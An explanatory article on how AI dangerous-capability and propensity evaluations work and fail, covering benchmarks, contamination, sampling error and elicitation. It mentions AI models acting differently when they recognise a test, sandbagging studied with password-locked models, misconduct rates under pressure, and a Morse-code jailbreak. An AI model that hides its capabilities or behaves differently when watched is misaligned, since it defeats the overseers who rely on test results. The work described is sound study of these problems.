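# Dangerous-capability and propensity evaluations of AI: how close they are to engineering practice

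## What the evaluations measure and what engineering practice would require

AI evaluations are tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for safety, defined them for the US standards agency NIST as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run them, mostly on large language models like those behind ChatGPT. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Those decisions depend on the tests' predictive validity, which is how well a result predicts what happens outside the test.

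Two kinds of tests are relevant to serious harm from AI. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers draw out its best performance. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do without being asked to.

### Capability and propensity

METR, a research organisation formerly known as ARC Evals, ran an early capability evaluation in 2023, when Kinniment and colleagues examined whether language models could replicate themselves. In such a study, testers assign the task and equip the model for it, so the result does not measure how often the model would attempt the task unprompted. *PropensityBench* (2025) instead measures propensity, meaning what models would do if given dangerous tools. OpenAI's o3 had a propensity score of 2.2 percent under standard conditions and o4-mini 7.8 percent; under pressure, rates rose as high as 59.3 percent.

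A capability evaluation looks for the most a model can do, because a malicious user needs only one method that works and can keep trying after the testers have stopped. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) illustrates this with an invented cooking assistant and two safety questions: how to take chips out of a deep fryer and how to take a cake out of an oven. With an ordinary prompt, the assistant recommends a utensil and gloves, and its risk score is 0 out of 2. When the same model is asked the same questions with a prompt that describes a kitchen without utensils, it recommends using fingers for the chips, and the score rises to 1 out of 2. If the prompt also rules out gloves, both answers become dangerous. Every such score is a lower bound, because someone may still find a prompt that produces a higher one.

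That reasoning doesn't hold for propensities. With enough effort, a tester can probably steer most models into misconduct once, but a single case reveals little about how a model behaves when nobody is steering it. Testers need to measure how often the misconduct occurs across situations like those of ordinary use. That rate depends on the mix of situations, as the spread in *PropensityBench* shows, so testers have to specify which conditions count as ordinary. These may include pressure, since it is part of many real jobs.

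*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between capabilities and propensities in two formulas. In a standard model from psychological testing, the chance that a subject succeeds on an item is P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the subject's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. A propensity can do damage when it is too strong or too weak, so its formula has a lower limit L and an upper limit U: P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)), where θ is now the strength of the propensity and A scales the peak to 1. For example, a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500 have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A timid subject would take the first option and a reckless one the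 third, so only a moderate attitude to risk, which leads to the second, falls between the limits.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to steer six families of models towards one end or the other of four traits: a liking for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They estimated θ from one set of questions, then predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. Capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone, which is direct evidence for measuring both. However, none of the four traits is close to sabotage or deceit, and they deliberately made the questions easy so that ability would not interfere. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers further test material for the same statistical model.

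Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training to get a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the performance that testers failed to reach. A harness is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns during a task. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer's policy or a law requires some action. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release.

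### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a set of hacking exercises and its developer has to decide whether to release it. Basing the decision on that score requires five inferences, any of which can be wrong even if the others are right: that the score reflects hacking skill, that the testers drew out all of that skill, that the skill carries over from exercises to real networks, that conditions in the world would let someone use it to do harm, and that the harm would justify an action specified in advance.

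A model can score well on a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a program that judges whether a film review is favourable by spotting the film's title and looking up its average rating online. Such a program might do quite well on a standard test set with no ability to judge the tone of a review. Contamination, where a model has prior or illicit access to test answers, has the same effect. Saturation is a separate problem, in which all the best models score near the top and the test can no longer distinguish between them.

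An evaluation can also miss a skill that a model has. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) describes how Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a new way of combining many sampled answers. Under a plain majority vote over 32 samples, OpenAI's GPT-4 still scored higher. Days later, Microsoft published a prompting method that narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record. The ranking of the leading models changed with the technique, so a low score under any one technique is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

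Gal uses a case outside AI to illustrate the problem of predicting real-world behavior from test results. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen cars switched into a low-pollution mode under laboratory conditions. On the road, the same engines emitted nitrogen oxides at around 40 times the permitted level. The laboratory readings were accurate but useless for predicting emissions on the road. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could open a similar gap between a model's test results and its behavior in actual use.

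Whether a real skill leads to harm depends on things outside the model. Burden points out that a model that can find vulnerabilities in software helps defenders as well as attackers. If a network's owners have already run the model on their own code, an attacker may find little left to exploit. Burden adds that most people have skills they could use to hurt others but don't use them that way. When a model acts on its own, its propensities take the place of the attacker's intentions, which is why *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing propensities.

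Developers may accept that a danger exists and still not act on it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 warned that the model might help people to locate obscure public information, such as nucleotide sequences for anthrax, and to identify vulnerabilities in code. OpenAI released the model anyway. Burden reads the release and the patches that followed it as signs that safety was an afterthought. That reading may be too hasty, since OpenAI could have judged the risks tolerable, but outsiders cannot check that judgement when the warning isn't tied to any action. The *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* advises designers to work out first what action their test should trigger.

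If each of the five inferences in such a chain held with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the rest, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time. The independence is a simplification, and the burden of proof also depends on the result. If a model breaks into a test network, it has shown that it can, but if it fails, the result is informative only if the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded in 2025 that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cited a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release.

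### The call for a science of evaluation

This kind of testing is new. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) treats a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues as a model case of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to provoke harmful output. Also in 2022, Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of test questions. METR's self-replication study and a paper by Shevlane and colleagues on tests for "dangerous capabilities" followed in 2023, when several large developers also set up their own red teams.

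By January 2024 developers had tied AI evaluations to responsible scaling policies, their written commitments about safeguards for more capable models. Apollo Research expected laws to follow and companies to challenge unwelcome results in court. It argued that the evaluations would not withstand that scrutiny. Trivial formatting changes had shifted the scores of some open models by up to 76 percentage points, and relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1) could change accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

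Apollo Research compared the field's prospects to the history of aviation. In the early 1900s, pioneers mainly tried to get aircraft to fly reliably at all. Between about 1920 and 1950, governments and industry settled on basic standards, with the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 as landmarks. After about 1960, statistical analysis backed the standards and regulators enforced them in detail. By Apollo's account, practitioners in a mature field can answer six questions about any test: what exactly it measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, whether its results hold in other conditions, whether a rerun gives the same result, what statistical guarantee it supports, and how well it predicts the behaviour of future systems.

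Researchers who had worked on AI evaluation for years were sympathetic but slightly annoyed. The AI Evaluation Digest, a newsletter linked to José Hernández-Orallo of Cambridge and Valencia, applauded the initiative in its *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Burden, a colleague of his at Cambridge, made the case more fully that July, arguing that "evals" had become the name of one narrow practice, looking for faults. A red team's failure to find faults does not show that a model is safe, and when the team does find one, the developer retrains the model, producing a new black box that needs testing again. Burden's more serious objection was that the practice counts a model as capable of a behaviour if the behaviour is merely possible, which is no basis for predicting what the system will regularly do.

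Burden wanted evaluators to borrow from psychology instead, and to infer underlying abilities from how performance falls as tasks get harder. For a maze-solving program, the useful result would be the largest maze it can reliably solve, because the percentage it solves depends on which mazes the tester included. He conceded that the borrowing has limits, because psychologists score people against a large and stable population, and AI models do not form one.

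The charge of reinvention is only partly right. Apollo Research had credited earlier work on fairness audits and benchmarks, though its argument makes little use of measurement theory from psychology, which is central to Burden's case. Burden's remedy is better suited to predicting ordinary performance than to helping a developer worried about one catastrophic misuse, who needs to know whether that misuse is possible at all. His point about circumstances and incentives seems a good reason to add propensity tests, but a weaker reason to give up capability tests.

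The literature on AI evaluation is split into isolated traditions. Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers into six traditions and found 72 that used benchmarks, 13 in the "Evals" tradition and 4 that measured effects on people in real use. The traditions also use the same terms differently. A regulator uses a "capability evaluation" to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while a business uses one to judge whether the system can automate a job.

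In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic drew three lessons from older fields: tests must track real-world performance, measures need repeated refinement, and institutions need funding. They supported the first lesson with a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. For the third, they noted that running HELM, a broad academic test suite, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in access fees and 20,000 hours on specialised chips.

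### Five criteria, and a comparison with car safety

Weidinger and colleagues' most developed comparison is with cars. Early safety policy aimed at drivers, through education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept rising, and attention moved to the "crashworthiness" of the vehicle, which European rules later extended to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A 1966 US law created the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It regularly measured braking and handling, enforced its standards, and by the early 1980s had caused the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres. A 2015 agency report estimated that 613,501 lives had been saved between 1960 and 2012, though this is the regulator's own figure and does not isolate what testing contributed.

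The comparison with engineering has limits. A crash test establishes a car's minimum performance under stated conditions, whereas a capability evaluation is meant to establish the most a model could do under any conditions, which is much harder. Much of a car's working environment can be described by speed, temperature and the state of the road, but a chatbot's environment has no comparably short description. Weidinger and colleagues add that generative systems are open-ended by design and can respond differently to the same input. Engineers also make aircraft safe by restricting them to the conditions in which they were tested, and developers could similarly restrict a model's tools and uses.

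With those reservations, we can draw five criteria of engineering practice from the texts above and the record of car testing. The list is this reference's own synthesis.

1. Measurement with a stated error. If a model solves 5 of 10 tasks, its true success rate lies anywhere between about 24 and 76 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence, before any allowance for a poor prompt. Apollo Research's example of a mature claim is that a bad outcome occurs less than once in 10,000 normal uses. Supporting it at the same confidence would take roughly 30,000 representative trials without one bad outcome.

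2. Agreement between independent testers. Two teams that test the same model for the same property should get the same answer within the stated error, or find out why they did not. Weidinger and colleagues recall that early thermometers disagreed, and that the disagreement pushed their makers towards more reliable liquids. Gal would also separate the people who design a safety measure from the people who attack it, because the designers try to close loopholes and the attackers profit from them.

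3. A known relation to real outcomes. Somebody has to compare test results with what later happens in use and publish how closely the two match. Volkswagen's laboratory figures failed on exactly this point. Weidinger and colleagues give a milder case, in which AI-written code passes its functional tests but users misunderstand and misapply it, so that later tests ought to cover legibility as well.

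4. Agreed thresholds with agreed actions. The parties settle before the test which result leads to which step, as an emissions limit does for a car. Burden would go further and, for powerful or safety-critical systems, bind developers by international rules to follow the recommendations of an independent evaluation.

5. Failures that people investigate and correct. Volkswagen had to recall 8.5 million cars in Europe alone. In medicine, reports to a US database of adverse events helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17 followed. The correction should reach the test as well as the product: after a database of incidents with medical devices revealed failures that varied by patients' race, US health authorities issued new guidance on who should take part in trials.

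## Shared test suites: saturation, contamination and faulty questions

Most of the papers that Burden and colleagues sorted used shared test suites, also called benchmarks. A suite has fixed tasks and a fixed way of marking answers, so different teams can test different models and compare scores. Testers should be able to state the error in their results and agree with each other more easily here than anywhere else in AI evaluation. But models have outgrown leading suites within about two years, and audits have found faults in a large share of the questions.

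### How a suite turns a task into a score

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a competitor breaks into a deliberately flawed computer system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such exercises from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. One of them, MOTP, imitates a login page that asks for one-time passwords. The model receives an instruction to capture the flag on a named server, plus a copy of the site's source files with a dummy flag in place of the real one. One file contains the username and password, both "admin". Another checks the one-time password with a loose comparison that also accepts a value of the wrong type, so an attacker can pass the check without knowing the one-time password.

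The model works in a container, a sealed-off environment that runs Kali Linux, an operating system with hacking tools. It writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. In the main runs, the model had 15 rounds and a single attempt. A program then checks whether the string the model submits matches the flag, and the model's score is the share of tasks where it does.

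An all-or-nothing mark doesn't show partial progress, so Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into smaller questions. On MOTP, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly and captured the flag, but it failed to name the file that contained the password bypass. Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Of the eight models tested in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5 percent of the tasks without hints. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each exercise typically tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack may chain several vulnerabilities.

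The Virology Capabilities Test covers knowledge of laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments, and it needs no target system. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the 107 text-only questions. A score that low may mean that the questions are hard or that experts dispute some of the official answers, but the score alone can't show which.

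The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. A model that outscores the experts could probably give useful laboratory advice, but finding out whether a novice could act on it requires experiments with people.

### What Inspect standardises

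Two teams could run MOTP with different prompts, tools and time limits and publish different results under the same name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains Inspect, an open-source framework that removes some of this variation. Every test in Inspect has the same parts: samples (the individual questions or tasks), tools, a scorer, a number of repetitions called epochs, and a log of the run. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made tests, including Cybench. AISI created the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It held more than 70 tests when its maintainers described their first eight months in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025).

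Contributors adapt a published test to the framework, run leading models on part of it and check that the scores fall within 5 percent of the original ones. Mismatches are fairly common, because authors often don't publish settings such as the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. To save money, contributors often run only 10 to 20 percent of the questions or stop after spending $100, which makes the check weak. On 50 questions with half answered correctly, chance can move the score by 14 points either way, so it could explain either a match within 5 points or a mismatch.

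The tester still decides how to prompt the model, what tools to supply, how long to let it work and how often to repeat each task. Abbas and colleagues ran models without special prompting so that none would gain from extra effort by the testers. This is sensible for comparing models, but it makes the score a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve. Any gaps in the shared tasks also carry over into the tester's evaluation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes tasks whose instructions omit a file path that the grader expects, so the model has to guess it.

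### Sampling error and when to stop

Even with identical settings, every score has a sampling error, because a suite contains only some of the tasks its designers could have chosen. If a model solves a proportion p of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 40 tasks and 50 percent success, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/40) = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 15 points, to either side, so the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from roughly 35 to 65 percent. Halving that interval would take four times as many tasks.

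Comparisons between models need the same care. In the first Cybench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 of the 40 tasks and GPT-4o solved 5. If we treat the two scores as independent, the gap of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points. Abbas and colleagues prefer a paired analysis, which averages the models' differences on each task, because some tasks are hard for every model. If Sonnet had solved the same five tasks as GPT-4o plus two more, the margin would shrink to about 7 points, which is still larger than the gap, so we could not tell which model was better.

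Repeating a task averages out random variation between a model's runs but doesn't add new tasks. One of Anthropic's tests was based on flaws in the Firefox 147 browser. Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, five times on each of 50 groups of crashes, for a total of 250 runs. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. The runs therefore provided much less evidence than 250 independent tests would have, and Anthropic added a version of the test without those two bugs.

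Repeats also cost money. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) calculates that a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions takes a million model calls. Pilditch, who works at AISI, built optstop, a tool that ends sampling early where more runs would add little. After each batch of results, it computes a credible interval for each item and for each pairing of a model with a task. This is the range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, by default 97 percent. Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a width the tester chooses. A width of 0.05 means 2.5 percentage points either way. If that precision is out of reach, optstop can also stop once the interval has nearly stopped narrowing.

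Early stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare, because one success in 200 attempts at an attack may be the most important result of the test. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so it collects more data. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying the tool first on finished data, then alongside a full run, and only then letting it stop a test.

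Pilditch tried early stopping in nine settings, covering three types of score and three levels of performance, and let every test run to its planned length of about 2,000 trials for comparison. Stopping early would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the trials. The average score would have moved by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest shift was 0.022. These results are good, but they come from academic tests with many items and ten repetitions of each. None of the nine settings had a success rate below 1 percent, so the safeguard for rare successes was never used, though Pilditch checked it separately.

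The savings will probably be smaller on a suite like Cybench. The simple formula above requires about 1,900 different tasks for a 97 percent interval 5 points wide at 50 percent success. A 40-task suite falls far short of that precision, however often the tester repeats it. AISI acknowledges that leaner designs save fewer trials, but says cutting even a few is worthwhile when each one is long and expensive.

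### Saturation

The best score on Cybench rose from 17.5 percent in August 2024 to a reported 100 percent in April 2026. Anthropic confirmed the second figure in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but it ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, citing infrastructure constraints. The model solved each of those 35 in all ten attempts. Anthropic also warned that its figures might not match its earlier ones, because it had found grading errors that marked successful submissions as failures. It concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most capable models.

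The usual formula gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, which can't be right. A better method is to find the lowest true success rate that would still produce 35 successes out of 35 at least one time in twenty. That rate is about 92 percent, if the 35 tasks are a fair sample of their kind. They may not be, since Anthropic chose them according to what its infrastructure could run.

FrontierMath does not test dangerous capabilities, but it shows saturation especially clearly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, commissioned hundreds of original mathematics problems for it, the hardest of which, Tier 4, are research-level. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the best model solved about 5 percent of the 50 Tier 4 problems at their launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6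 percent (42 problems) on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch fixed or removed 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, as it reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Even if no model could have solved those 19 at launch, a score of 5 percent on the original 50 problems would equal only about 8 percent on the 31 that needed no correction. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise.

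Test designers can delay saturation by starting with much harder questions. El Filali and Bedar suggest that the best models should score between 0.1 and 10 percent when a test comes out, and they consider a test already dead if the best model starts at 80 percent. FrontierMath Tier 4 started within the suggested range but lasted only 14 months. A test so hard that every model scores zero gives no warning until the first success.

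A saturated test can still provide evidence of danger. If a model solves nearly every professional hacking exercise, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the skills those exercises require. The test also remains useful for smaller or openly available models, because their progress towards the maximum score shows how fast a skill is spreading. But it can't show how far the strongest models' skills exceed what it tests, or whether the latest model is more dangerous than its predecessor.

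Harder tests did separate the models. On CyberGym, a suite of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Outside testers also found limits that could not be seen from a perfect Cybench score. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, but it did not complete another simulation involving industrial control systems. By September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was citing newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, along with the Firefox test.

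### Contamination and faulty tests

The best-documented failures of a shared suite concern SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. OpenAI had used this kind of coding progress in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code before the repair, and must write a fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. The original suite, from 2023, had many unfair problems, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

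That review missed a lot. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

- 35.5 percent had tests that were too narrow and insisted on one particular implementation. For example, one test loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
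- 18.8 percent had tests that were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One came from a repair of three separate faults, but the description covered only one of them.
- 5.1 percent had other problems.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the 500. If the flawed tests rejected every correct answer, a model that had never seen the official fixes could not score above 83.6 percent. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9 percent, close to that limit. Sampling error on 500 problems at that score is about 3.5 points either way, so faulty tests were potentially a much bigger source of error than chance.

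The 83.6 percent limit isn't strict, because a flawed test may still accept some correct answers. A programmer might happen to pick the function name the test expects, and o3 may have solved some of these problems occasionally. However, a model that scored 95 percent would have to pass at least 57 of the 82 flawed tests. Lucky or shrewd guesses could explain a few of those passes, but so many would be easier to explain if the model had seen the answers.

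OpenAI found evidence that models had seen some of the test problems during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included details of a later release of the software that explained what the hidden tests would look for. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, using the official fix as a guide. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced fixes from short hints. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited one problem's description and fix when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI checked whether GPT-5 had leaked the answer in its strongest examples.

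These examples show that all three models had seen at least some of the material in training. They don't show how many points each model gained from it, and OpenAI gave no estimate. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison from another hacking suite that gives a better idea of the size of the effect. A Claude 3 model beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a student competition but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The fall to zero fits contamination well, though the 2023 exercises may also have been harder.

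OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended another suite, SWE-bench Pro. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of that suite too and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. The public part has 731 tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, so roughly 220 of them would be broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro mainly because it found much less contamination there. That finding still stands, but a suite with little contamination can still have many faulty questions.

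### Private questions, fresh questions and audits

Keeping questions private is the most direct protection against contamination. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. For tests on weapons, secrecy also keeps hazardous material out of circulation. But it prevents outsiders from checking the questions, and FrontierMath's faults went uncorrected for a long time. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final count was higher. Independent access to the questions is more important because OpenAI helps fund the project while its models compete on it.

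Public questions let other people repeat a result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, and in the process found and fixed problems in the software it was using to run the tests. Testers don't always run the same set of public questions. Epoch, which now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed", uses only 484 of its 500 problems because the others don't work on Epoch's systems.

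New questions protect against contamination only until later models train on them. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks came out after December 2023, and all but one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had training data that ended by then. Those tasks have now been public for years, so a model from 2026 may well have trained on solutions to them. Mythos Preview's perfect score could be partly due to memorized solutions, although its results on newer tests make that unlikely to be the main reason.

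Audits can repair a test suite, but they take a lot of expert time and tend to look for only one kind of error. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model had failed, a method that finds tests that reject correct answers but is likely to miss tests that accept wrong ones. How much a repair matters also depends on how the scores are used. Correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to posts by Epoch that appear in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors would therefore have mattered little to someone choosing the best model, but a developer that had promised new safeguards at a score of, say, 50 percent could have had a model pass that threshold without knowing it.

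Every repair or replacement also makes old and new scores harder to compare. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as a function of the model's ability, the prompt and tools, the computing budget and the grader, plus random error. That function changes with each version of the test, so measuring a trend across versions requires a set of models that have taken both. Costa compared two versions of a broad academic exam, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, using the six models with scores on both. With six models, the smallest detectable distortion between the two scales was about 25 percent, and detecting one of 10 percent would take about 23 models.

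Testers can restore some comparability between old and new scores by running older models on the new version of a test. Epoch did so after its June 2026 update. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records which models' scores Epoch changed after finding two faulty problems in January 2026. For private tests, the harder problem is giving outsiders access without leaking the questions. In 2025, when no standard procedure for this existed, Abbas and colleagues proposed a central, trusted one. It would let an independent team rerun a virology test, for example, or check its answer key for errors.

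## Experiments on how testing effort changes the result

Even a test with a flawless answer key gives a misleadingly low score if the testers don't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Such a score is only a lower bound on those abilities, so researchers run elicitation experiments to measure how much it rises with more effort. They keep the model and the tasks fixed and vary the prompt, tools, harness, computing budget or fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples).

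*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it has been given, and possesses it if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt. For translating French words, "imitate a professional translator" is a reasonable prompt, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not, because it supplies the skill. By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability.

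### Early estimates and models with a known ceiling

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. They converted every gain into training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, because the original studies used different benchmarks. If a technique lets a model trained with compute C match one trained with compute C′ without the technique, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

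Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would have, and the fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues estimated them from results in other papers and ran no experiments of their own, and because a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks.

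METR (2024) measured how testing effort changes results on 195 tasks, which included programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In a simple harness, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5 percent of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI had fine-tuned by June 2023 solved 30 percent. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

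METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it well. METR also said its estimate might be too low because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's own service and the tasks weren't specifically about dangerous skills. Two open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so testers can easily lower a score by accident.

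Neither study could measure how much performance remained undiscovered, because nobody knew the best score the models could reach. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password gave them a known maximum. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password and compared the result with that maximum.

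Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When testers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, still often worked. Fine-tuning on poor examples left the score below the ceiling, no matter how many were used, which is a serious limitation if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

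*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for recovering skills that a model hides. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), the earlier study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover them but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, could not. The 2026 paper disputes the finding about steering. Its more selective form of steering matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models, though it recovered nothing from models with a different kind of lock that reroutes those signals at every step.

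These successes may not carry over to harder cases. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a method's success on a model that is trivially easy to unlock doesn't show that the method is powerful. Most password-locked models have been that easy to unlock.

### Score against computing budget

METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK's AISI in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular describe tests on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 100 times METR's figure. It also used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long record with a summary so that the model can keep working.

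Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive when evaluators repeat many tasks many times, but an attacker with one target could easily afford a 50-million-token budget.

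AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of token budget as a time horizon, defined here as how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, since AISI has said elsewhere that the longest task in its cyber suite takes 12 hours. For another recent model, the same increase raised the horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

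AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens, so a low budget makes progress look slower. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

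The gains are much smaller in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity, with the same harness throughout and five attempts per task in each condition. The table compares the usual testing budget with the largest one in the experiment.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
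|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
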